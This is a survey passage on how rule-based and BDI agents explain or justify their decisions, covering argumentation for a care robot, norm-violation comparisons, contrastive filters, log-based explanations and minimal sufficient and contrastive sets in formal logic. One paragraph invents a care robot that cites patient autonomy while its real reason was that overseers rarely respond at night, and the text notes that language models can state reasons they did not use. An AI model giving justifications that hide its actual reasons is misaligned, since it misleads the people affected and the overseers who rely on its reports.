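Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe a robot that assists an elderly person. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to looking for a task. It chooses like this:

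1. It reduces what it senses to a list of true or false statements, such as "the patient refused medication".
2. A decision tree, learned from an ethicist's examples, scores each action on seven duties, from 2 (satisfies the duty well) to −2 (violates it badly).
3. The robot compares the actions in pairs, using a principle made up of ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for the difference between the two actions' scores on every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.
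4. It performs the action that comes out first.

A learning program derived the ten clauses from pairs of actions on which ethicists had agreed.

In the worked example, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has given a reminder, and the patient has refused. The robot's battery is full. These are the scores of four actions on the four duties where they differ from zero:

| Action | Stay ready for work | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
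|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

To explain the choice, Liao and colleagues use formal argumentation, a branch of logic for reasoning with conflicting information. An argument derives a conclusion from assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. The argument for charging, for example, assumes that the scores for charging are acceptable. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A complete extension is a set whose arguments do not attack one another and that contains exactly the arguments it defends. An action is fully justified if its argument is in every complete extension, and rejected if a fully justified argument attacks its argument. When two actions are each preferable to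 the other under different clauses, each can be justified in one extension but not in another, and the principle gives no reason to choose between them.

The example has ten arguments. Four are for actions, and the other six each claim that an action's scores are unacceptable because a better action exists:

| Argument for | What the attacking arguments cite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | (no attackers) | Justified |
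| Notify | Warn is better by clause 5 | Rejected |
| Seek task | Warn is better by clause 7; notify is better by clause 7 | Rejected |
| Charge | Warn is better by clause 7; notify is better by clause 7; seek task is better by clause 4 | Rejected |

Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so that argument stands, as do the three attacks that rely on it. Those three defeat every argument that relies on notifying or seeking a task. Of the three attacks on charging, only the one based on warning survives, so the explanation includes only that one. Clause 7 requires a lead of at least 1 on avoiding harm, and warning leads charging by 2. The robot didn't charge because sparing the patient harm mattered more than staying ready for work, even though warning reduced the patient's autonomy somewhat. The explanation omits the duty to do good because both actions violate it equally. To justify the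 warning, it gives only the argument for warning and the fact that nothing attacks it.

Liao and colleagues prove that the arguments always justify the same actions as the robot's own sorting. The explanation is also faithful in that it uses the robot's actual scores and clauses, but it doesn't cover how the robot arrived at the scores. Most people would expect the answer to "why didn't you charge?" to be that the battery was full. The explanation can't include this, because what the robot senses affects the choice only through the decision tree that produces the scores, and the tree even gives charging a point for readiness. The explanation also can't include a reason for clause 7, since Liao and colleagues leave the link between the clauses and the ethicists' cases to future work. A family that objects to the clause is in the same position as MYCIN's physicians, who could read the rule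 about tetracycline but not the reason for it.

Neither reminding nor engaging satisfies any duty here, so the program drops both before the comparison and has no arguments about either. It therefore has no basis for explaining why the robot didn't repeat its reminder.

Facts can also be disputed. In a second example, the sensors report that the battery is both low and full, and that it is behaving abnormally. Under one rule, a low battery is not full. The rule that a full battery is not low applies only to a normal battery, so the robot accepts that the battery is low. It still warns the patient before charging.

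### Reasons that were enough and reasons that were needed

The answer about charging is true but could mislead. If the robot had been unable to warn the patient, it would have notified the overseer instead of charging its battery. By the published numbers, warning also beats charging under clause 10, although the example doesn't list that attack. So if the designers deleted clause 7, the robot still wouldn't charge, but nothing would then put warning the patient ahead of looking for a task.

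In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney distinguish sufficient reasons, necessary reasons, and necessary parts of sufficient reasons. Their agent, HERA, represents ethical principles as logical formulas, which it uses both to judge whether an action is permissible and to extract the reasons for that verdict. Clause 7 is a necessary part of a sufficient reason. Together with the scores for warning and charging, it is enough to reject charging, but the scores alone don't determine the verdict. Clause 7 isn't a necessary reason, because clause 10 would have led to the same rejection. Later work computes such reasons as minimal sets of facts.

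### Comparing the rules that each course would break

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, compare whole courses of action. Their robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, and it can afford only one of them. It could also walk out without paying. It has two rules, which apply to each item *o*:

- G¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)): never leave the shop holding something it has not bought.
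- F(leave ∧ holding(*o*)): at some point, leave the shop holding the item.

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The penalty for breaking a rule is the number of items for which the rule fails. The robot can trade off rules of equal priority by weight, but no amount of success on a lower-priority rule makes up for breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves.

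When someone asks why a statement is true of what the robot did, the program takes these steps:

1. It checks the statement. If it is false, the robot corrects the questioner. Asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It looks for a course of action that would have made the statement false. If there is none, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible.
3. If there is one, the program compares the rules that the two courses break, and the robot reports whether the alternative would have been worse or just as good.

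Suppose the question is why the robot did not leave the shop with everything. That is indeed what happened, and the program finds a way to have done otherwise: pick up both items, pay for the watch and walk out. The comparison looks like this, with a third course that matters for another question:

| Course of action | Items taken without paying | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave (what it did) | 0 | 1 |
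| Buy the watch and leave with both | 1 | 0 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |

The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but this would have broken more important rules. If the person keeps asking, it lists the steps of the alternative, names the violation (leaving with glasses it had not bought) and says this is worse than leaving without the watch.

When asked instead why it didn't *buy* everything, the robot replies that this was impossible. Its answers to the two similar questions thus distinguish a forbidden option from an impossible one. The method can also report that there was no reason for a purchase, whereas a program built to find a reason for every purchase would have to make one up. When someone asks why the robot bought the glasses, it says that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and on request it describes buying the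 watch instead.

All this assumes that the robot followed the best policy for its rules and that its actions always have the expected results. If chance plays a part, comparing against one alternative course is not enough, because the same actions could turn out well or badly. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how an agent should then explain a bad result. The robot can also report that it ranks stealing as worse than disappointing the customer, but it cannot explain why.

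They tested the dialogues on 89 people, who read five transcripts and rated three statements: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it made decisions, and trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. Some read the full dialogues above. Others read vague one-line answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, or answers with the logical formulas pasted in almost untranslated. The full dialogues scored significantly higher than both on the two statements about understanding. On trust, the full dialogues scored significantly higher than the pasted formulas (p = .004) but not the vague answers (p = .060), although the paper's conclusion claims an advantage over both. The vague answers and pasted formulas were weak alternatives to compare against, and, as in the survey about SAM, people only rated their own understanding.

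### Breaking a rule knowingly, and proving permission

The shopping robot would never steal, because its ranking doesn't allow it. Other agents can weigh the drawbacks of complying with a norm and choose not to. Winikoff and colleagues turn each norm into a small goal-plan tree, with one plan for violating it, one for complying, and one for when it doesn't apply. The agent chooses between these plans as it would between any others. Winikoff and colleagues note that some older BDI programs instead suppressed any plan that a norm prohibited, so the agent could not decide to break the norm.

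In their example, an agent travelling to work needs a ticket for public transport. The ticket costs 1, and the expected fine for travelling without one is 1.5, allowing for the chance of not being caught. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values paying for public services, then compares the result with the expected fine. It buys the ticket if the factor is 0.5, but knowingly travels without one if the factor is 2. If it has a car and driving is cheaper than either option, it drives, although nothing forbids taking the train.

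Winikoff and colleagues leave explanations that mention norms to future work, but the example already shows how such an explanation could go wrong. "Passengers must have a ticket" is a good justification for buying one, but the agent bought it because the ticket cost less than the expected fine. A listener who heard only the justification would be surprised if the agent travelled without a ticket after a price rise. For the driver, the explanation "Driving was cheaper" is true but leaves out that a norm about tickets changed the decision.

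*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) is a framework for systems shared between organisations, such as hospitals that pool medical records for research. An agent must justify each action to others with enough information about the applicable policies to prove that the action is permitted, and any other agent can check the proof. The information comes from agreements, which the parties negotiate in advance and seldom revise, and from statements by individual agents, such as Bob's consent to sharing his X-rays with hospitals in the EU. Nobody sees all the policies, partly because policies can be sensitive too. For example, a requirement to prove that Pam consented to the use of a cancer patient's file reveals something about Pam. Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that no later statement or agreement can overturn a finding that an action was permitted at the time.

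An agent in such a system might withhold a record because the patient refused, or because the patient's consent hasn't reached it yet. In the second case, "I couldn't prove that I was allowed to" is a better answer than "it was forbidden", because the person asking learns what to send. The framework leaves each agent to decide what it wants to do, so a valid proof shows that the agent was allowed to share a record, but not why it did.

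### Whether a justification is enough

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that a justification is more useful than an explanation to people subject to automated decisions. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the donation service will test it. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

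They think the motivating reasons of opaque machine-learning models can't be identified. Popular tools fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one decision, and the formula for the next applicant may be different. Trust doesn't depend on understanding, either. People rely on paracetamol although nobody fully knows how it works, and they would lose trust in a transparent system for allocating kidneys if they learned that it marked down patients with red sports cars. A patient placed low in the queue needs to hear about medical need, the chances of success and the fairness of the criteria. Similarly, an appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't investigate what really motivated the judge.

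The idea is recent in writing about AI. Robbins argued in 2019 that the decision needs explaining, rather than the person or system that made it, and Babic and colleagues see their proposal as a way to explain decisions. They still favour simple, readable models where these work. They also doubt that a program should produce the justifications, because facts alone don't determine which ethical principle should come first. The care robot produces its justifications automatically, but its principle came from ethicists' verdicts.

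Some philosophers go further and argue that a system that can justify its decisions doesn't need to be transparent as well. Such systems often rely on proxies. If a program recommends against a treatment partly because of the patient's postcode, knowing this won't tell a doctor whether the advice is right, but a justification that points out a side effect the doctor overlooked will. Even for detecting unfairness, these philosophers think it is better to check whether the justifications are consistent from case to case.

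The obvious reply is that a good justification can accompany a decision made for other reasons. In an invented case, the care robot has learned to notify overseers only by day because they rarely respond at night. When a family asks why it didn't report a pill refused at night, it cites the patient's autonomy. Each such answer is reasonable by itself. An audit of hundreds of them might reveal that the robot cites autonomy only at night, but the family has just one. Had they known the real reason, they could have arranged for someone to be on call. Babic and colleagues concede a similar point in a footnote about their appeals court. They accept that evidence of the trial judge taking a bribe would matter even if the written opinion were sound.

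The case for justification alone is strongest when the system only recommends. If a doctor finds the justification convincing and acts on it, it becomes the real reason for the treatment. When an agent acts by itself, no person decides on the basis of its justification, so whatever actually determined its choice will determine the next one too. Liao and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Ye and Johnson in which justification changed users' attitudes to a system more than other types of explanation did. This persuasiveness is an advantage if the system used the reasons it cites, as the shopping robot did when its program chose actions by counting rule violations. Language models can state reasons they did not use, so users cannot assume the same of them.

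## Questions that narrow the answer: dialogue and contrast, 2021 to 2026

An agent can answer briefly if it explains only the difference between what the user expected and what happened, but it often has to guess what the user expected. In Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (2021), the user and the agent find this difference by questioning each other. In Winikoff's approach, the user names the expected action in the question, and the agent leaves out reasons that are irrelevant to that action.

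### Finding where two versions of events differ

Dennis and Oren use a small BDI language in which a program is an ordered list of plans. Each plan has a guard (the beliefs that must hold before the agent can use the plan), some changes to the agent's beliefs, and usually an action. The agent repeatedly takes in new information, selects the first plan whose guard holds, and carries it out. A trace records the agent's beliefs, plan and action at each time step.

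Each participant in the dialogue has a trace. The agent's trace shows what happened, and the user's shows what the user thinks should have happened. If the two contain different actions, the participants must disagree about which plans exist, how the plans rank, or what the agent perceived. The dialogue works backwards in time to find that disagreement:

- If the user asks why the agent didn't do something, the agent asks why it should have.
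- To explain an action, a participant names the plan behind it. The other can accept this, ask why the agent would select that plan, name a different plan, or reply that their own list has no such plan.
- If the participants have named two different plans, either of them can end the dialogue by stating which one has priority.
- To explain the selection of a plan, a participant lists the beliefs in its guard and the period during which each one held. The other can accept or dispute each belief.
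- To explain a belief, a participant names the perception or the earlier plan that produced it.

In one example, a Mars rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a second location to drill. At time 15 it perceives that the terrain is no longer safe, so it stays at the waypoint. The user asks why it didn't drive on at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The user cites the plan to drive on and the three beliefs behind it: the rover had been at the waypoint since time 14, had held its goal since time 11, and had believed the terrain to be safe since time 6. The rover agrees with the first two but replies that it stopped believing the terrain was safe at time 15. When the user asks why, the rover says it perceived that the terrain was unsafe. The user had missed one piece of information, and the two don't discuss their shared beliefs any further.

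The explanation function of *Why Bad Coffee?* rejects questions about omitted actions, but this dialogue can start from one, even if the agent did nothing instead. If a user asks the coffee agent why it didn't leave Ann a note, the agent can ask which plan they had in mind. It can then dispute one of the beliefs in that plan's guard or reply that it has no such plan. The agent could also give the second reply if asked why it didn't use the vending machine, but that wouldn't explain why it had no plan for using the machine.

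The dialogue has a similar limit when the disagreement is about priority. In another example, a robot inspects barrels at a storage site, and the user asks why it didn't inspect the wall. They find that both inspections were due, but that the robot's list puts the barrels before the wall and the user's list has the opposite order. The dialogue ends there, because the robot has no reason for the order of its list.

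Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, essentially because the explanations keep moving to earlier times. They also prove that if the traces differ in an action, some dialogue finds the cause. But the participants may miss the cause if one of them accepts a claim that contradicts their own trace. Each dialogue is only certain to find one disagreement, so the user may have to correct their version of events and start again.

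The proofs also assume that both participants apply the language's rules without mistakes. The participants in the printed dialogues do so because two programs wrote both sides, including the one labelled "human". A real user is more likely to have a vague expectation that the rover would keep going than a list of plans and dated beliefs. Davies and Esfandiari, who propose another method in *Ex-Plan* (2026), object that a user may have to ask many questions before reaching the decisive fact.

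### Why the agent pursued one goal and not another

The rover's goals are just beliefs that its plans add and remove. Agents with several competing goals need a fuller account of why they pursued one and dropped another. Winikoff names as the closest earlier work to his own a 2023 paper in which Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla explain which goals an agent selects rather than which actions it takes.

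Work of this kind draws on belief-based goal processing, a model in which a goal must pass several stages before the agent acts on it. Roughly, something must activate the goal, the agent must not believe the goal is impossible or already achieved, the goal must take priority over any conflicting goals, and the agent must believe it has the means to achieve the goal. The agent's beliefs determine whether a goal passes each stage, so an explanation can compare which stages two goals reached.

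The invented agent had an hour for its errands and got coffee but didn't post the parcel. If the post office was open, the agent dropped the parcel when choosing between competing goals, and it should explain that there wasn't time for both errands and that it preferred the coffee. If the post office was closed, the agent ruled out the parcel because posting it was impossible, and its preference for coffee made no difference.

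### How the foil filters the reasons

Winikoff's method starts from the goals, beliefs and valuings that explain an action X in a goal-plan tree. A foil F works as a filter on these. The program finds the last choice that X and F share, which is the lowest point in the tree that lies above both, and then filters each kind of reason:

1. **Goals.** It drops any goal that lies above both actions, because that goal is equally a reason for either.
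2. **Conditions of the chosen branches.** It drops those that lie above both actions and keeps those that apply only on the way to X.
3. **Preconditions.** It keeps those of X and drops those of earlier steps. By asking about X, the user implies that X was the first thing that surprised them.
4. **Rejected options.** It keeps failed conditions and preferences from the last shared choice and from any choices between there and X. It drops those from choices higher up.

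Let above(N, X) mean that point N lies above X in the tree, and let last(N, X, F) mean that N is the last choice X and F share. The program keeps a goal or branch condition at N if

above(N, X) ∧ ¬above(N, F)

and keeps the reasons for rejecting other options at N if

(above(N, X) ∧ ¬above(N, F)) ∨ last(N, X, F)

It always keeps the condition attached to X itself.

In Winikoff's staff-card example, the coffee agent gets its own card to use in the kitchen. If the user asks why it got its own card rather than a colleague's, the last shared choice is the one between the two cards, and only two of the six reasons remain:

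| Reason | Where it comes from | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen | A goal above both actions | No |
| A staff card was available | The condition of the kitchen branch, above both actions | No |
| Ann was out | The earlier choice between kitchen, office and shop | No |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | The same earlier choice | No |
| It had its own card | The condition of the action itself | Yes |
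| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | The last shared choice | Yes |

The filter works less well if the user asks why the agent got its own card rather than going to the shop. The last shared choice is now at the top of the tree, so there is nothing above it to drop, and the definition keeps all six reasons. Two of them are irrelevant. Ann's absence doesn't explain why the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop, and neither does its preference for its own card. Lipton's Difference Condition would exclude both. They remain because the filter goes by a reason's position in the tree, and at a shared choice it keeps the reasons for rejecting every option, not just the foil. (If the agent tries its options in a fixed order, the filter does drop any that come before the foil.)

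### Valid foils and unstated ones

A valid foil, F, is an action that the agent could have taken in place of X but didn't. Checking this directly would mean exploring the possible sequences of actions, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The lowest point above both X and F must be a choice between options, and X and F must each be a possible first action of their own option.

In the coffee tree, getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop are all valid foils for getting one's own card. But going to the kitchen is not a valid foil for going to the shop, because the kitchen option begins with getting a card. A user who asks "why the shop rather than the kitchen?" has named the alternative's second step, so an interface would have to translate the question into one about the first step.

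People often leave the foil unstated. If they ask only "why did you get your own card?", the program finds every valid foil and drops a reason only if it would drop that reason for all of them. The answer is therefore the union of the answers for the separate foils:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), taken over every valid foil f of X

This keeps every reason that the user's actual foil would have kept, as long as that foil is valid. In the staff-card example it also removes none, because the shop foil alone keeps all six reasons. For some other questions, the formula, taken literally, gives an empty answer. Going to the kitchen, for example, is never the first action of an option, so it has no valid foils.

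Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, with two to five branches below each goal, roughly like the tree Broekens and colleagues used for their pancake-making agent. For each action in a tree, the program generated a situation in which the agent would take it, then counted the reasons in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for every valid foil. As full explanations grew past ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly level. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two existing trees, for an elevator controller and a logistics program.

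The method is therefore most useful for large programs, where full explanations are hardest to read. How much it shortens explanations depends on the shape of the tree. Winikoff notes that every contrastive explanation for a given tree has the same length on the very regular trees that an earlier generator produced. The test also measures only the number of reasons, not whether the remaining ones are those a user would want.

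### When the foil is not the one people had in mind

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people he had recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 because the participants had failed attention checks and another 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Participants read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared both explanations for each scenario:

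| What the system did | Contrastive explanation, shortened | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| It mixed them by hand | I do not have a mixer | Contrastive |
| It flipped the pancake with a spatula | I have a spatula | Full |
| The drone, low on battery, flew towards a charging station | I did this instead of charging because I was not at the station | Full |
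| It gave supplies to a first responder | I did this instead of going to the depot because I am with the responder and have the supplies | No significant preference |
| It flew towards the depot | I am not holding the supplies and am not at the depot | No significant preference |

The spatula example shows how a badly chosen foil can remove the reason a person wants. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which also requires the first side to be ready, so the filter removed that fact. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would learn only that it had a spatula. Winikoff thinks this may explain why people preferred the full explanation.

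The charging scenario seems to have the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so people would probably ask why it went to charge instead. But the contrastive explanation used charging immediately as its foil and left out the low battery. The study's clearest preference was in this scenario, for the full explanation (p = .000009). The contrastive explanation named its foil, but since it was the wrong foil, naming it evidently didn't make up for the missing reason.

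Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, but in his study the participants asked no questions and he chose the foils. The study therefore tests how people react to foils they didn't choose, and contrastive explanations might do better in a real exchange. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what people would get wrong and wrote contrastive explanations to match, which is another way to find a foil when the user doesn't name one.

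### Trust in the two systems

After the three scenarios for each system, participants rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The medians were:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |

Full explanations have two possible values because the paper gives the values in one order when comparing full with contrastive explanations, and in the opposite order when comparing full explanations with none. The preprint and the published version both have this inconsistency. In either order, full explanations have the lowest median for both systems.

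People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both the robot (p = .009) and the drone (p = .042) significantly more than people who saw full ones. But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no explanation, so the study doesn't show that contrastive explanations increased trust.

Winikoff found stronger evidence of harm when he asked participants whether the system had done what it should. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less likely to think so than people given none (p = .010 and .012). In the first two scenarios, people given contrastive explanations were more confident that the robot had acted correctly than people given full ones. Winikoff also claims in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but that difference was not significant.

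He suggests that people lose confidence when an explanation is too long or complex. The full explanation for the spatula had only four short reasons, but two were nearly the same, "I want to cook pancakes" and "I want to make pancakes". Repetition may have been more of a problem than length.

Two of the drone's full explanations also seem to contain a mistake. In the last two scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation lists "a task to guide the first responder" as a reason. The filter removed this reason from the contrastive explanations, so only the group with full explanations read it before rating the drone. Their lower trust may have been a reasonable response to an explanation that didn't match the scenario.

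Winikoff excluded 27 people for inconsistent answers because their short and long trust ratings differed by at least 2 points on a ten-point scale. Trust was one of the outcomes he was measuring, so these exclusions could have changed the comparison between the groups.

Even if contrastive explanations did increase trust, this wouldn't show that people understood the systems better. Both systems acted sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was always the right response. The study didn't test whether the same explanations would also make people trust a robot that had made a mistake, which would be harmful. As in the survey about SAM, participants only rated their own understanding. Those given contrastive explanations rated it higher in only one of the six scenarios (p = .041), which could easily happen by chance in six comparisons.

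In a study of autonomous vehicles that Winikoff cites, Omeiza and colleagues (2021) measured more than trust. They found no significant difference in understanding between people who read contrastive explanations and those who read ordinary "why" explanations, but the contrastive group was significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. The accountability result is more useful evidence because it concerns something people could do with the explanation.

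### Finding the event that ruled out the foil

A goal-plan tree describes what a program can do, but not when a condition failed during a particular run or what made it fail. Davies and Esfandiari's method, Ex-Plan, gets this information from a log. It takes an action and a foil, and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the plan that produced the action.
2. It finds the plans that include the foil, and selects the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of the plan that ran.
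3. It lists the preconditions that only the foil's plan has: Δ = Pre(foil's plan) \ Pre(actual plan).
4. For each of these, it searches the log backwards for the last event that made the condition false before the agent selected its plan.
5. It reports that event, the selection of the actual plan, and the action.

In Davies and Esfandiari's main example, a household robot goes to the fridge for a beer, finds none and orders five. The user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan reports when the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge. They describe this belief as the only difference between the plans, but their formula gives two, because the plan for fetching a beer also requires that the robot isn't already holding one. That condition was true, so Ex-Plan finds no event that made it false, and its answer is still correct. Davies and Esfandiari work out that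 Winikoff's method would also give the lack of beer as the reason, but not the event that revealed it.

How much the user learns depends on how the programmer wrote the conditions. In another example, a car usually turns right at an intersection, but turns left after a report of heavy traffic. The right-turn plan requires the car to have chosen the route to the right, so the basic answer to why it didn't turn right is that it had dropped that route. This is faithful, but it almost repeats the question. The traffic report caused the change of route, but Ex-Plan can cite the report only if the log links the two. In a dialogue like the rover's, the user could ask "why?" again.

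Ex-Plan also can't explain a preference unless the log records why the agent selected its plan. If both plans were possible, as when the coffee agent has a staff card and prefers the shop to the kitchen, no failed condition explains the choice. The user also always has to supply the foil. Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on three small programs and did not test it on people.

### Reasons with a time attached

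*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) includes preferences and attaches a time to every reason. The times matter when an agent repeats itself, as in the paper's example of a cleaning robot that uses the same plans to check one location after another for garbage. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the program gives eight reasons in the printed excerpt. Five are goals. The other three are that there was no garbage at time 1, that there was garbage at time 2, and that the plan for a clean location didn't apply at time 2. Without the times, the first two would contradict each other. The last two express the same fact, so the answer is longer than it needs to be.

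As it runs, the agent reports its goals, beliefs, plans and actions to a separate program, the explainer. Another agent can ask for reasons by sending an "AskWhy" message that names an action, a time and, optionally, a foil. The asking agent suspends the task that prompted the question until the reasons arrive in a "TellWhy" message. If the action didn't happen at that time, the list of reasons is empty. If the question includes a foil, the explainer applies the same filter as in the staff-card example.

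Winikoff and colleagues apply the method to Jason, a language in which an agent uses the first suitable plan in the order the programmer listed them. The explainer reports why earlier plans were unsuitable, but it reports a preference only if the program contains separate information about preferences. This is more faithful than presenting the programmer's order as the agent's preference.

They argue that their simplifying assumptions can add unnecessary reasons to an explanation but can't make it incorrect. This claim depends on an accurate log, and they translated the log in their example by hand. They also haven't tested these explanations on users, who would have to make sense of goals with names like "ensure_pick_rec".

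### Explanations for different readers

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) deal with that last problem by explaining Jason agents at three levels, which Winikoff and colleagues list as implementation, design and domain. For the robot that ordered beer, the three answers might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Level | Why the robot ordered beer |
|---|---|
| Implementation | In cycle 8 the program removed available(beer,fridge) and selected plan p5 |
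| Design | The robot had the goal of bringing its owner a beer and believed that the fridge was empty |
| Domain | There was no beer left, so the robot ordered more |

All three answers are faithful. A programmer could use the implementation answer to find a faulty plan, while the robot's owner would probably want only the domain answer. Davies and Esfandiari point out that the framework adds context to events in the log but doesn't compare what the agent did with an alternative. Changing the level changes only the terms of the explanation, so an owner who expected the robot to go to a shop for the beer would still need a contrastive answer.

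## Explaining a refusal that has several independent reasons, 2018 to 2026

On the day the staff card was missing, the coffee agent had two separate reasons to stay out of the kitchen, so an answer that named only the card was true but incomplete. An incomplete answer matters more when an agency refuses someone's application, because the applicant may correct the stated problem, apply again and be refused again. Researchers have used formal logic to work out when this will happen.

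### Two kinds of minimal set

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, treat a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) as a function D from facts to decisions. Let x be the actual case. A set of facts S is sufficient if

D(y) = D(x) for every case y that agrees with x on S.

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it stops being sufficient if any fact is removed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, pair it with the contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set C such that

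D(y) ≠ D(x) for some case y that agrees with x on everything outside C.

The first answers "why?" and the second answers "why not?". In this formal kind of contrastive explanation, the foil can be any other decision, whereas a contrastive answer in a dialogue has a particular foil. The difference disappears when a program can only accept or refuse, because there is only one other decision.

Shih and colleagues use the example of a university that decides on applicants from four facts: whether they have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and have good enough grades. The program calculates a probability from these and admits anyone who reaches 50%. The last column below follows from the probabilities they print:

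| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal sets whose change can alter the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four | Admitted | {experience, grades}; {experience, first application, exam}; {first application, exam, grades} | {experience, grades}; {experience, first application}; {experience, exam}; {grades, first application}; {grades, exam} |
| Has experience and is applying for the first time | Refused | {exam, grades} | {exam}; {grades} |
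| Has good grades only | Refused | {experience, first application}; {experience, exam} | {experience}; {first application, exam} |

The second applicant was refused for one reason made up of two facts, so passing the exam or improving the grades would be enough for admission. The third was refused for two reasons, but both include the lack of experience, so that fact was necessary for the refusal. For the first applicant no single fact was necessary, because the university would still have refused them if any one of the four had been different.

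The third applicant's other route is to pass the exam and be a first-time applicant, which is impossible for someone who has applied before, so a minimal change in the logic may not be one that a person can make.

### Why each set meets every set of the other kind

Ignatiev and colleagues showed that either kind of explanation determines the other. The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose S is sufficient and changing only the facts in C can alter the decision. If S and C had no fact in common, changing C would leave S untouched, and S would still fix the decision. So they must share at least one fact.
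2. Now suppose C contains at least one fact from every minimal sufficient set. The facts outside C then contain no complete sufficient set, so they don't fix the decision, and some change to C alters it.

The contrastive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that contain a fact from every abductive explanation. The same argument works with the two kinds swapped. Ignatiev and colleagues took the result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faults. Conflicts and correction sets in planning are related in the same way.

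Therefore, if changing one fact alone would alter the decision, that fact belongs to every abductive explanation. Debrief could find only such facts by deleting one item at a time. When two reasons have no fact in common, no such fact exists.

### What the sets cost to compute

A program can find one abductive explanation by starting with all the facts and removing them one at a time. After each removal, it uses a solver to check whether the remaining facts still guarantee the decision, and puts the fact back if they don't. This takes only one check per fact, but each check can be hard because the solver has to confirm that no combination of values for the removed facts would change the decision. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), in the general logical form of the problem, checking that a set is minimal is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP,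 for which no known method is always fast.

The result may not be the shortest explanation, or the only one. Shih and colleagues examined a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. One of its decisions had 30 minimal sufficient sets, and even the smallest contained nine votes. They speed up the search for such sets by first converting the classifier into a diagram that a program can search efficiently, but the conversion is itself NP-hard.

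Contrastive explanations usually take less computation to find. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding one takes fewer solver calls. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all of them for a decision tree in polynomial time, which isn't true of the sufficient sets. Finding the smallest abductive explanation from a list of contrastive ones is NP-hard, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice.

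Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for models trained on six datasets, including ones on loans and reoffending. Each model used 50 small decision trees per category. Listing the explanations for one case took an average of 0.1 to about 17 seconds, depending on the dataset. Contrastive explanations contained 1.4 to 3.6 facts on average and were generally shorter than abductive ones. Rule systems for benefits or access often depend on far fewer facts than a large model, so a program may be able to check every possible case.

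### The family that fixes the stated problem

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, applies these ideas to a family that wants public housing in the United States. The family's income is low enough, but its net assets exceed $100,000 and it owns a home that it could live in. Under the federal rules, each of these facts bars it from public housing:

| | Owns a suitable home | Owns no suitable home |
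|---|---|---|
| Assets above the limit | Refused | Refused |
| Assets within the limit | Refused | Admitted |

Gemma-4-12B, a language model, received the rules and the application and explained that the assets were too high, citing the right regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse the application because of the home.

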